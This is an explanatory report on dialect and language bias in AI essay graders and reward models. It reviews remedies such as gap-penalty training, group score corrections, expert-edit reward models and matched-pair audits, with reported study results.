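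The best evidence for scoring content alone comes from Walsh and Ivan (2026), *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* Their system, designed not to reward language proficiency, grades short answers about situations such as a dispute between two students leading a group project. A language model checks each answer for relevant behavior, such as suggesting a way to resolve the dispute. A statistical model fitted to human ratings then converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

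Walsh and Ivan randomly altered characters in 545 answers and scored them again. With 30% of characters altered, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98, although a person could barely read the text. At 40%, it fell to 2.24.

However, a grader that can decode random typos might still misread dialect features such as habitual "be", which is spelled correctly and depends on grammar for its meaning. The method also requires developers to list in advance what a good answer contains, which they can do for a dispute over a group project but hardly for a novel.

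### Rewriting into standard English first

A developer could have one model translate every text into SAE and another grade the translation. If the criterion is mathematical or scientific content, this removes the dialect that the grader might penalize. This is still only a proposal for grading, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which translating dialect into SAE within the prompt left significant performance gaps.

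Translation can also change the answer. In the math study by Siedahmed and colleagues, a researcher's translation reversed a student's meaning. If a model made the same mistake, a correct answer could lose marks. Translation could also improve an answer by making a vague sentence precise. To treat students equally, the developer would have to rewrite everyone's work, including essays already in SAE, and even then the vaguest writers might gain the most.

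When voice is the criterion, translating a text into standard English removes what the grader needs to judge. A grader given only the standard version of the passage about Miss Opal would miss the narrator's resentment and score the translator's version of the narrator. A translated TOEFL essay would likewise show the model's command of English instead of the test taker's.

### Training on matched pairs

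Developers who can retrain a grader can penalize the score gap directly. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this for paraphrases. They started with responses that already had quality scores and had a language model paraphrase each one. Applied to a standard text and its variant, their training formula is

loss = (r(standard) − s)² + λ × (r(standard) − r(variant))²

where s is the correct score for the standard version. Training tries to make the loss as small as possible. The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalizes the gap, and λ sets how much the gap matters. Wu and colleagues usually set it to 10.

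Suppose an essay deserves an 8, and the grader gives 8 to the standard version and 6.5 to an equally good AAE version. Without the second term, the loss is zero, so training changes nothing. With λ at 10, the loss is 10 × 1.5² = 22.5. At first, training reduces this loss by both raising the AAE score and lowering the standard one. If it could move the two scores freely, they would soon meet near 7.25, and the first term would then slowly raise both to 8.

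Wu and colleagues compared a reward model trained this way with an ordinary one. They measured how often each preferred the better of two responses, first on the original items and then on altered ones, with changes such as typos or extra quotation marks:

| Type of item | Original items: ordinary → gap penalty | Altered items: ordinary → gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
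| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases alone made the model more accurate on altered items in three of the four categories, but lowered its accuracy on the original items by about 2 to 6 points. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to select responses, a Llama judge preferred the new model's selections in up to 59% of cases.

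The evidence on dialect is weaker. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the trait ratings it had given the SAE version. When the trained model rated tweets separately, the effect sizes shrank for only six of the 12 traits. When it saw both versions together, the effect sizes shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper also contradicts itself about articulation, one of the traits closest to a writing criterion. Its introduction lists articulation among the improvements, but its results section says the gap grew.

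The source of the pairs also matters, because a grader trained on AAE generated by rules might learn to accept "deh owner of deh device" without becoming any fairer to the AAE that people write.

The gap penalty is wrong when a prompt asks for a particular style. Suppose that a user requests a story with an AAE narrator. The AAE version deserves an 8, and the standard version, which ignores the request, deserves a 4. Even if the training data includes both correct scores, the loss becomes

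(r(AAE) − 8)² + (r(standard) − 4)² + λ × (r(AAE) − r(standard))²

This is smallest when the gap is 4/(1 + 2λ). With λ at 10, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 0.19, and the scores are about 6.1 and 5.9. A writing model trained on those scores would gain very little from using the narrator that the user asked for. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation could magnify the difference again, but only if the drafts were otherwise about equally good.)

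The simplest fix is to apply the penalty only to prompts that leave the style open. For fiction, a developer could instead compare the gap between the grader's scores for two versions with the gap between skilled readers' scores, and penalize the difference. That would preserve a fair preference for one version, but it is untested and would require human scores for many pairs.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers another way to make a feature count only where it is relevant. Some of its training pairs differ in a quality that matters for the question, and the better answer is labeled. Other pairs combine two answers with a question that neither addresses, and these are labeled as ties. A reward model that favors bullet points everywhere should then learn that they add nothing to an irrelevant answer. A similar method might teach a grader to reward AAE narration on request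 and ignore dialect otherwise, but it would also need tie labels for equally good, relevant answers in different dialects.

Adjusting a model's internal activity may also reduce a dialect preference without retraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* identifies a pattern in that activity associated with dialect, then adjusts the activity while the model runs. This improved the match between a text's dialect and the model's preferred continuation about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and light retraining. The experiment tested continuations, not grades, and the method requires access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services rarely provide.

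### Correcting scores by group

If a grader is too harsh on everyone, a developer can compare its scores with human raters' scores on a sample of essays and correct the difference. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that this method can fix. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. But adding a point to every score leaves the gap between two groups unchanged, so the developer needs a separate correction for each group to close it.

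The TOEFL results show the danger. Among essays that human raters had put in the high band, Gemma's scores averaged 0.30 points higher for the European group than for the East Asian group. A developer could close the gap by subtracting 0.15 from the first group's scores and adding 0.15 to the second's. Now take two equally good essays, one by a German speaker and one by a Japanese speaker, that both deserve 4.25. (This ignores rounding and assumes that each writer is typical of the group.)

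| Cause of the gap | German speaker: before → after | Japanese speaker: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the grader | 4.40 → 4.25 | 4.10 → 4.25 |
| Real differences between the groups' essays | 4.25 → 4.10 | 4.25 → 4.40 |

The correction removes the penalty if the gap is all bias. If the gap reflects real differences in quality, the grader was already fair, and the correction creates a 0.30-point gap between equally good essays.

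The gap could also be partly bias and partly an effect of rater error. If rater error made up 30% of the variation in human scores, as in the earlier example, an accurate grader would show a gap of about 0.24 points in the high band. Only 0.06 points would then be bias, and the full correction would remove five times as much as it should. Gayed argues that researchers must settle the cause of the gap before anyone corrects the scores.

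Group corrections also need group labels. A grader usually doesn't know a writer's first language, and a correction based on a broad label can be wrong for a whole subgroup. Italian speakers' scores were almost exactly average for their bands, so a correction for all European-language speakers would lower their scores for no reason. Even an accurate label is a poor guide to an individual writer. A Japanese speaker whose essay has none of the features the grader marks down would still get the group's bonus.

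### Different raters and expert edits

Mire and colleagues list unrepresentative sampling in preference data as one possible source of bias in reward models. One remedy would be to have people who know AAE rate texts written in it, since they could tell whether a writer knows the dialect well or is guessing. This proposal has not been tested directly. The raters would also need to know what each text is for, because AAE speakers may prefer SAE from a chatbot and AAE from a novel's narrator.

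For literary prose, developers could train graders on skilled writers' edits. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paired 1,282 machine-written paragraphs with expert writers' revisions and trained reward models on 1,000 of the pairs, treating the revision as better. One advantage is that an editor can fix a bad paragraph, while an ordinary rater may have to choose between two bad ones.

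The team tested its models on 4,729 judgments from five datasets. The table gives accuracy for the best of them and for three general graders:

| Grader | Average over five datasets | Pairs by two human writers | Crowd judgments of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert edits | 74.3% | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 64.3% | 67.5% | 59.6% |
| Skywork reward model | 60.5% | 34.0% | 55.8% |
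| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 47.7% | 55.4% |

Much of the new model's lead comes from choosing human prose over machine prose. An AI detector, which doesn't measure quality, averaged 65.0%. When humans wrote both texts in a pair, the new model did no better than o3. This comparison is more relevant to a novelist who writes in fragments, because both the fragments and the conventional version could be human work.

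The model was more useful for improving machine drafts. Nine professional writers ranked a first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision that the model scored highest of 20. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the model on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point.

Expert judgment is expensive. The 300 rankings in this test cost about $3,000, at $100 for every ten sets, not counting the original edits. Experts also have their own tastes, and a reward model trained on their edits will learn not to penalize sentence fragments only if the experts leave them in. All the original training pairs began as machine prose, so they mainly show how to repair it. Before comparing famous authors with language models, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 paragraphs of published human writing to the training data,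 because the first version had not fully learned to reward better human prose.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

A developer can also avoid the general grader and train a writing model directly on one author's books. The model then learns that author's habits, whether or not a grader would reward them.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with expert writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The team then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one author at a time. Readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

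The table shows roughly how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are conversions from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA-trained readers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| 28 MFA-trained readers | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| 516 general readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
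| 516 general readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal among 28 experts, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% after the AI was fine-tuned. The 131 lay judges preferred AI writing in both conditions. They tended to cite flow and clarity as their reasons, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and syntax.

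General readers slightly preferred the prompted prose that experts mostly rejected, so a reward model trained on general readers' choices could push a writing model away from what experts value. Fine-tuning on books produced prose that both groups liked and that had a more recognizable style.

Neither study was designed to test dialect or sentence fragments. The human writers were also imitating other authors, so the results don't show that readers prefer the AI's writing to the original authors' work. Fine-tuning a model on the work of a novelist who writes in African American English might preserve the narrator's grammar, but someone who speaks the dialect would need to check it.

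The method is cheap, at a median of $81 per author for training and generating the raw text. But it needs a body of work to learn from, which a student or first-time novelist doesn't have, and it produces a model of one writer's style. It also raises questions of permission, and authors have brought many lawsuits over the use of their books in AI training.

### Auditing a grader before use

None of these remedies is certain to work, so a developer has to measure the gap before and after applying one. Jadhav and colleagues recommend auditing any grader with altered versions of the same answers before a school adopts it. They also recommend restricting automated grading to objective tasks for now. That would avoid the worst deductions they found, but schools would give up automated essay grading, which could save them a great deal of work.

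Close agreement with human scores does not show that a grader is unaffected by irrelevant features. In the peer-review experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers more closely than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835 on the study's measure). Yet of the six models, it had the strongest preference for confident wording.

An audit should use matched pairs in the variety and genre the grader will face, preferably written by people who know both. It should also measure how much the grader's scores vary by chance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review the same 10 papers ten times. On a 1-to-10 scale, the typical standard deviation for a single paper was 0.48 points with GPT-5.5 and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

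A score gap is the difference between two noisy scores, so its noise is about 1.41 times that of a single score. With 100 pairs, each version scored once, noise alone would give the average gap a margin of error of about 0.13 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.34 for Gemini. An auditor could detect a quarter-point penalty with GPT-5.5 but might miss it with Gemini. To measure Gemini's gap as precisely as GPT-5.5's, the auditor would need nearly seven times as many pairs, or nearly seven scores for each text. Repeated scoring would not remove a bias, though, because Sunkavalli found that averaging a judge's scores makes them more stable but no more accurate.

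If the audit finds no gap, the auditor should repeat it with a grader told to reward style, as in the peer-review experiment. This checks whether the pairs differ enough to reveal a penalty.

Written feedback needs its own check, because a student could get a fair grade along with unfair comments. In the peer-review experiment, native-like English hardly affected the overall ratings, but reviewers praised the presentation of the native-like papers more often and criticized it less.

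The auditor should also report each variety and genre separately. A grader that takes a point off AAE essays and adds a point to AAE stories has an average gap of zero, which hides the penalty on essays. Separate results require more pairs, however. Testing three varieties in three genres, with 100 pairs for each combination, would take 900 pairs.

Finally, an audit applies only to the model version tested. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and overall scoring harshness changed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes. That check would not reveal a new dialect gap unless the essays included matched pairs, so a developer who changes models should repeat the full audit.
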